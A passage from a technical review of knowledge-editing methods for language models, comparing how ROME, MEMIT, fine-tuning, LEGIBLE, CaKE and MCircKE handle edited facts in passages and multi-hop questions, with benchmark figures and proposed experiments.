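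Removing $C$ also removes the term that protects other subjects. Liu and colleagues argue that this protection is unnecessary, because keys for different subjects have an average similarity of only 0.04, and scores on unrelated facts fell by one point. But an average could obscure the riskiest cases, such as "John Smith" and "Will Smith", which end in the same token and may have much more similar keys than two random people do.

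### What one storage point can hold

ROME and MEMIT treat the last token of a name as the place where the model looks up a person. For a given name and preceding text, each layer produces a single output at that token, whatever question follows. This output can carry several facts because later attention layers can select the one that fits the relation, as Geva and colleagues described. But the facts are not stored in separate fields, so changing John Smith's country alters the same vector that carries his sport.

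This is a limit of the editing methods and doesn't show that unedited models have the same difficulty. Enrichment builds up a person's facts over many layers, and a neuron of the kind Yona and colleagues describe would give access to those facts without storing them. MEMIT also edits several layers, but it splits one change across them.

Fine-tuning does not assign one value to one key. In Dong and colleagues' test, it did about as well when the edited facts were all about John Smith as when they were about 100 people, which supports the view that the conflict comes from the key-value design. But it was not a good alternative, because its success rate ranged from 23% to 73%, and GPT-J and Llama-3 8B retained only 22% to 27% of unrelated facts.

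### Learning a new entity from its definition

A developer could give the model a description and let it infer the rest, instead of listing each fact separately. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023), using small, now outdated models. They trained each model on one defining sentence about something it had never encountered, such as a recent television series, a wildfire or an invented film director called Leighanna Smith.

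One test measured simple inferences. For example, a model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror serial should prefer "scared" to "athletic" as the completion of "Dracula makes me feel". In a harder test, the model had to fill gaps in Wikipedia sentences about the entity. Onoe and colleagues scored this test by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right words a higher probability. The table shows the results for GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters.

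| Use of the definition | Simple inferences: accuracy | Wikipedia gaps: perplexity | Gaps with the answer in the definition: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning on it | 57.7% | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| In the prompt | 60.0% | 22.5 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when the missing words appeared in the definition, but very little on the Wikipedia gaps as a whole. The same model used the definition well when it was in the prompt, so the definition did contain relevant information. The gain on simple inferences overstates how well the model can infer, since 92 of the 170 answers also appear in the definitions. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on similar entities from 34.1% to 18.3%, so the model was applying part of what it learned to the wrong subjects.

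Later work reports the same difficulty with facts that ought to change together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) illustrates its new method with a single example, an edit that moves LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. Every method changed his team, but all except the paper's own left the team's city or home arena unchanged. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that editing often made models more likely to support two contradictory statements among related facts.

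### Editing from a whole passage

Most information about people comes in paragraphs, and a model can learn a paragraph without learning the facts in it. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages and then asked about single facts. The models were worse at recalling facts that came later in the passage. On one measure of overlap with the right answer, scores fell by up to 56%.

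Zhou and colleagues then put the preceding part of the passage back before the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer, and the probability of the right answer almost recovered. If a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later says that he won the 2022 World Cup, a model may connect the victory to the whole preceding text and only weakly to Messi.

Training on each sentence separately, an obvious remedy, helped slightly with later facts but made recall of the earliest ones much worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recall fell because the model could no longer link "he" to the person's name. Their method, COIN, keeps the passage whole but trains the model to make similar predictions from the full text and from only the last few words. It reduced the dependence on context by 45.2%. The pronoun problem could still arise when a person's name lies outside those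 last few words.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (October 2026) that later facts in a passage receive too little training because their error is already small. By the fifth sentence, the preceding text makes the next words easier to predict even if the model has learned nothing new, so the weights change less. The error fell towards the end of passages even when the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the drop was not simply due to easier facts coming last in the original passages.

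Wu and colleagues compared five editing methods on Llama-3.1 8B. On one set of passages, the edited models scored 90% to 100% for reproducing the text, but gave the key phrase in only 17% to 44% of answers about single facts. Their remedy, FOVEATED, randomly shifts the position information of earlier sentences during training, which makes the context less reliable. It raised the best method's score on single facts from 43.8% to 56.8% and the worst method's from 16.7% to 25.6%.

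One example is a passage about Herlyn Espinal, a company founder who employs more than 50 people. When asked by name how many people Espinal employs, a model trained on the passage replied that Espinal is a politician and employs nobody.

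## When an edit changes whom a description picks out

Even a model that reliably recalls an edited fact may be unable to use it. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that Clara Lind, a fictional Swedish citizen, is now a citizen of Japan. "The country of citizenship of Clara Lind" should now pick out Japan instead of Sweden, so if someone asks for the head of state of her country, the model should name the Japanese emperor. Edited models often name the Swedish king or answer "Japan".

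### MQuAKE and the two-hop curse

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a widely used test of this ability. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, changed one or more facts in each, and had ChatGPT write three questions about each chain. One chain leads from the film character WALL-E to his creator, then to the creator's employer, Pixar, and its headquarters in Emeryville. If edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, the right answer for the headquarters changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

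The test included only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time, and a chain counted as answered if the model got any of its three questions right. The unedited model answered 40.5% of the chains. After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every separate fact for 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of them. After ROME edits, it answered 7.4%. When the model wrote out its steps, it answered 11.8% with MEMIT and 19.9% with ROME, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model.

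GPT-J is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of the same edits. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that facts written with classic editing methods often carry over to complex questions asked of recent models in an ordinary chat. The paper also found that after MEMIT edits, three models preferred the newly written object to the right answer in 70% to 75% of cases when asked about a different property of the edited subject. An edit to Clara Lind's country could therefore make "Japan" a more likely answer to any question that names her.

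The name *two-hop curse* comes from the original 2024 title of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Besides the test with two invented facts, the paper includes one closer to the Clara Lind case. This test linked invented people to real things, such as a favourite programming language. Llama-3 8B recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but combined them correctly only about 20% of the time.

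The paper suggests a cause similar to the inconsistency that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse. Training on "Clara Lind is a citizen of Japan" teaches a model to produce "Japan" as an output, but the model must use Japan as an input for the second hop.

### Locating the layers that read the country

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea inside Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B. It is a recent single-author preprint, so its results need independent confirmation.

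Shi separates two kinds of question that MQuAKE's overall score combines. If the edit changes the last fact in a chain, the answer is the new object, which the model has just been trained to say. Fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of these questions correctly. If an unedited fact follows the edited one, as in the question about Clara Lind, the new object is only the bridge to the answer. Fine-tuned models answered about 30% of these 213 questions correctly, although they nearly always recalled the new fact and usually knew the unedited one.

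Shi patched hidden states in unedited models to find where the bridge entity enters the second hop. The procedure has three steps, illustrated here with Japan as the bridge.

1. Record the hidden state at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan".
2. Give the model a question that describes Japan without naming it, such as one about the country of citizenship of a Japanese person.
3. Replace the hidden state at the end of the description with the recorded state from the same layer, and check whether the model gives the right answer.

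In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, patching in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, while patching in late layers had little effect. Naming the country in the question raised it to 34%, so patching gave half the benefit of naming the country. It gave about three-quarters of the benefit in Llama-3 and nearly nine-tenths in Qwen3. All the scores are low partly because Shi did not remove questions about facts the models had never learned.

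Shi then looked for the layer where the model stops using this state. For questions that the unedited model answered correctly, Shi blocked attention from later tokens to the end of the description, starting at a chosen layer. Qwen2.5 still gave 86% of the right answers when the block started at layer 22 and 99% when it started at layer 24, so it seems to need the state until about layer 24. But blocking from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the right answers across the three models. For the remaining right answers, the models must have used other words in the question or a shortcut.

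### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

"The country of citizenship of Clara Lind" ends in the same token as her name, so at "Lind" the model has to represent her country rather than the woman herself. After the edit, its state at that token should resemble its state for Japan.

Shi compared the model's state for the description with the unedited model's states for the new and old countries. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, it was closer to the new country in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after fine-tuning. The description usually still resembled the old country more, even though the fine-tuned model gave the new one when asked directly. The 23% shows that the measure is noisy, because before the edit the model had no reason to connect these people with their new countries.

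In a more convincing causal test, Shi replaced only this one state in the edited models with the unedited model's state for the new entity. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the editing method, to 54% or 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depended on which entity the state represented.

Shi concludes that the second hop is intact and only the description's state is wrong. The claim about the second hop is too strong, because the same replacement worked more often in the unedited Qwen2.5 (68%). The edited versions of Llama-3 (35% to 45%, compared with 57% unedited) and Qwen3 (45% to 51%, compared with 58% unedited) also fell short. Editing must therefore have weakened something else, perhaps the model's recall of facts about the new country or its ability to pass the country to the final token.

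### Training the description to match the name

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the description to produce nearly the same state as the name. Let $h_t(d)$ be the edited model's state at the end of a description $d$, such as "the country of citizenship of Clara Lind", and let $e_t$ be the unedited model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Both come from layer $t$, the layer where the second hop stops using the description. The method adds this term to ordinary fine-tuning:

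$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the state for Japan is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. A description with the state (0, 1) is at a squared distance of 9 + 9 = 18 from it, and dividing by 25 gives a loss of 0.72. If training moves the description to (3, 2), the squared distance falls to 4 and the loss to 0.16. Shi measured similar values on the test questions for Qwen2.5, where the median loss was 0.70 before the edit and 0.16 after LEGIBLE. After ordinary fine-tuning it was 0.79, so the description had moved slightly further from the new entity.

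A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, keeps the descriptions of three other people's countries where they were. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the new fact's words and $w$ is 3. The model itself supplies the wording of the descriptions, and the training includes no two-hop questions.

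The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions where an unedited fact follows the edited one. The column for original facts gives the unedited model's score on the same questions.

| Model | Original facts | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

The scoring was generous because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, in either of two forms of the question. Stricter scoring for Qwen2.5-7B, under which answers that named the bridge or the old answer also counted as wrong, gave 50% for LEGIBLE, 15% for fine-tuning and 35% for the original facts, leaving the order unchanged.

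A model does better with a fact edited by LEGIBLE than with one it learned in the ordinary way because LEGIBLE makes the description behave almost like the country's name, which ordinary training doesn't directly require. Shi tested this explanation by using LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. Accuracy on two-hop questions with new wording and new second facts rose from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Since the rewritten facts were true and already known, the gain must come from how the model represents them.

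The effect extended beyond the trained phrases. About three-quarters of the test questions for Qwen2.5-7B contained none of these phrases word for word, and the model answered 69% of those questions correctly, compared with 75% of the rest. The new wordings changed how the question described the country but still named the person, so they don't show whether the edit would work for a person identified only as "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

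LEGIBLE also damages other facts of the same kind. Changing Clara Lind's citizenship, for example, should not change anyone else's. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B kept 66% of its correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, and Llama-3 kept only 46%. Ordinary fine-tuning was worse, at 42% and 26%, but AlphaEdit kept at least 98% in both models. In a smaller test, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 64% to 80%, so more of this damage may be avoidable.

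### Practice in using the new fact

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, proposed instead to train the model on tasks that require the new fact. In one task, three people wear red, blue and green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, who is the subject of the edit. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page mentions that person's country. The first task requires the model to identify the person from a description before recalling the fact, and the second requires it to use the fact as an intermediate step in finding the page.

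Yao and colleagues based these tasks on an analysis of failed two-hop questions in unedited models. In some failures, the bridge entity was seldom readable at the final token, which suggests that it never got there. In others, it was often readable there but did not lead to the answer, and they think the signal was too weak. Practice should help the model both get the bridge entity to the final token and use it there.

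On MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, CaKE answered 61.4% correctly with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 24.9% for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the existing weights. With the same practice data, Shi found a much smaller advantage on two-hop questions, 75% compared with 71%. Besides using different questions, Shi's fine-tuning included six paraphrases of each fact, so some of CaKE's original lead may have come from training on each fact in more forms.

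On the 213 questions where the new object is only the bridge, Shi found no clear advantage for CaKE. It scored between 27% and 34% on the three smaller models, and the description's state was about as far from the new entity as after ordinary fine-tuning. This is evidence against the view that any practice is enough. But the book task leaves out part of what these questions require. Once the model has recalled "Japan", it can find the matching page number in the prompt, whereas it has to recall Japan's head of state from memory.

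Shi trained models on about five multi-hop questions per edit, which the models had written about the new object. This closer form of practice had a small effect, raising accuracy to between 34% and 38%. Five questions per edit may be too few to show what extensive practice could do.

### The wrong layer or the wrong circuit

Other researchers attribute these failures to the layer where an edit stores the fact. Storing it there may make the second hop start too late, as Biran and colleagues suspected happens in unedited models. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using ROME to write facts into different layers of GPT-J. It then tested *redundant editing*, which writes the same fact into several layers. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions.

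| Layers edited | Edit changes the first fact | Edit changes the second fact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The first two rows fit the theory, since an early layer is better for the first fact and a late layer for the second. But redundant editing helped only with the second fact. For edits to the first fact, such as Clara Lind's citizenship, six copies did slightly worse than one copy in layer 5.

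Some of the 39.8% may not reflect reasoning either. When the edit changes the second fact, the correct answer is the new object, and He and colleagues found that ROME can make a model give that object regardless of the question. Accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% with one copy in layer 5 to 50.1% with six copies. On a separate test of whether similar subjects kept their original facts, the score fell from 76.3 to 17.0.

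Two other results complicate the layer account. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an attempt to store first facts in layers 0 to 12 of Llama-3 8B and second facts in layers 12 to 24, after which the model still couldn't combine them. However, editing with AlphaEdit, which changes only early layers, led to correct answers on 46% to 53% of Shi's 213 questions, compared with 30% for fine-tuning. When the edit changed only the second fact, so that the question never named the edited subject, AlphaEdit's figure was at most 12%. Storing a fact in the right layer seems to help with some edits but not to be enough in general.

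Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, attribute the problem to the *circuit*, the set of attention heads and MLPs that carry information through the model for a particular task. In one GPT-2 Large example, they found components in the middle and late layers that were active for a two-hop question but not for its second fact alone. An edit based only on single-fact questions could miss these components.

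The MCircKE method first identifies the circuit from two versions of a question, one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and the other about the head of state of Lionel Messi's. It estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the difference in the answers, keeps the strongest few thousand, and trains only the components they join. On MQuAKE, GPT-2 Large then answered 50.4% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for CaKE and 24.1% for LoRA. With GPT-J, the lead over CaKE was smaller, at 59.3% to 56.3%.

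MCircKE's training text contains only the new fact, so practice with multi-hop questions can't explain its success. But MCircKE finds the circuit using a multi-hop question about the original facts, so a developer who changed Clara Lind's citizenship would have to anticipate that someone might ask about her head of state. The totals also combine questions where the new object is the answer with questions where it is only the bridge, so they can't show how far MCircKE solves the problem that Shi isolated.

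### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Shi's most useful comparison changed only the target for the description's state and kept the loss, layer and training procedure fixed. On the three smaller models, accuracy was between 62% and 71% when the target was the model's own state for the new entity, 22% or 23% when it was the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, and between 25% and 27% when it was the name's input embedding. What the description comes to represent therefore clearly matters, and training the right position at the right layer is not enough. Because LEGIBLE can still change weights in every layer, this comparison doesn't show which layers or components have to change.

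Testing the practice account requires many questions that draw on memory. A model could practise answering questions about the capital and currency of Clara Lind's new country, then be tested on its head of state. If accuracy rose while the model's internal state for the description still resembled Sweden, practice would have given the model a way to answer that Shi's account does not include. If accuracy rose only when that internal state moved towards Japan, practice would be another way to produce the change that LEGIBLE makes directly.

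Researchers could test the layer account by applying LEGIBLE's loss while training only some layers. Suppose training only early layers and training only middle layers moved the description's state equally close to Japan by the time the second hop began to use it. If the two versions were then equally accurate, that would suggest that the layer matters only through its effect on this state. If the early-layer version were still more accurate, the storage location would matter in its own right.

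To test the circuit account, one could take a model that answers correctly after an MCircKE edit and restore the internal state for the old country at the end of the description. When Shi did this with models trained by LEGIBLE, accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. A similar drop would mean that MCircKE also works by changing what the description represents. If the model still named the Japanese emperor, the edit would have given it a way to produce that answer without depending on that state.
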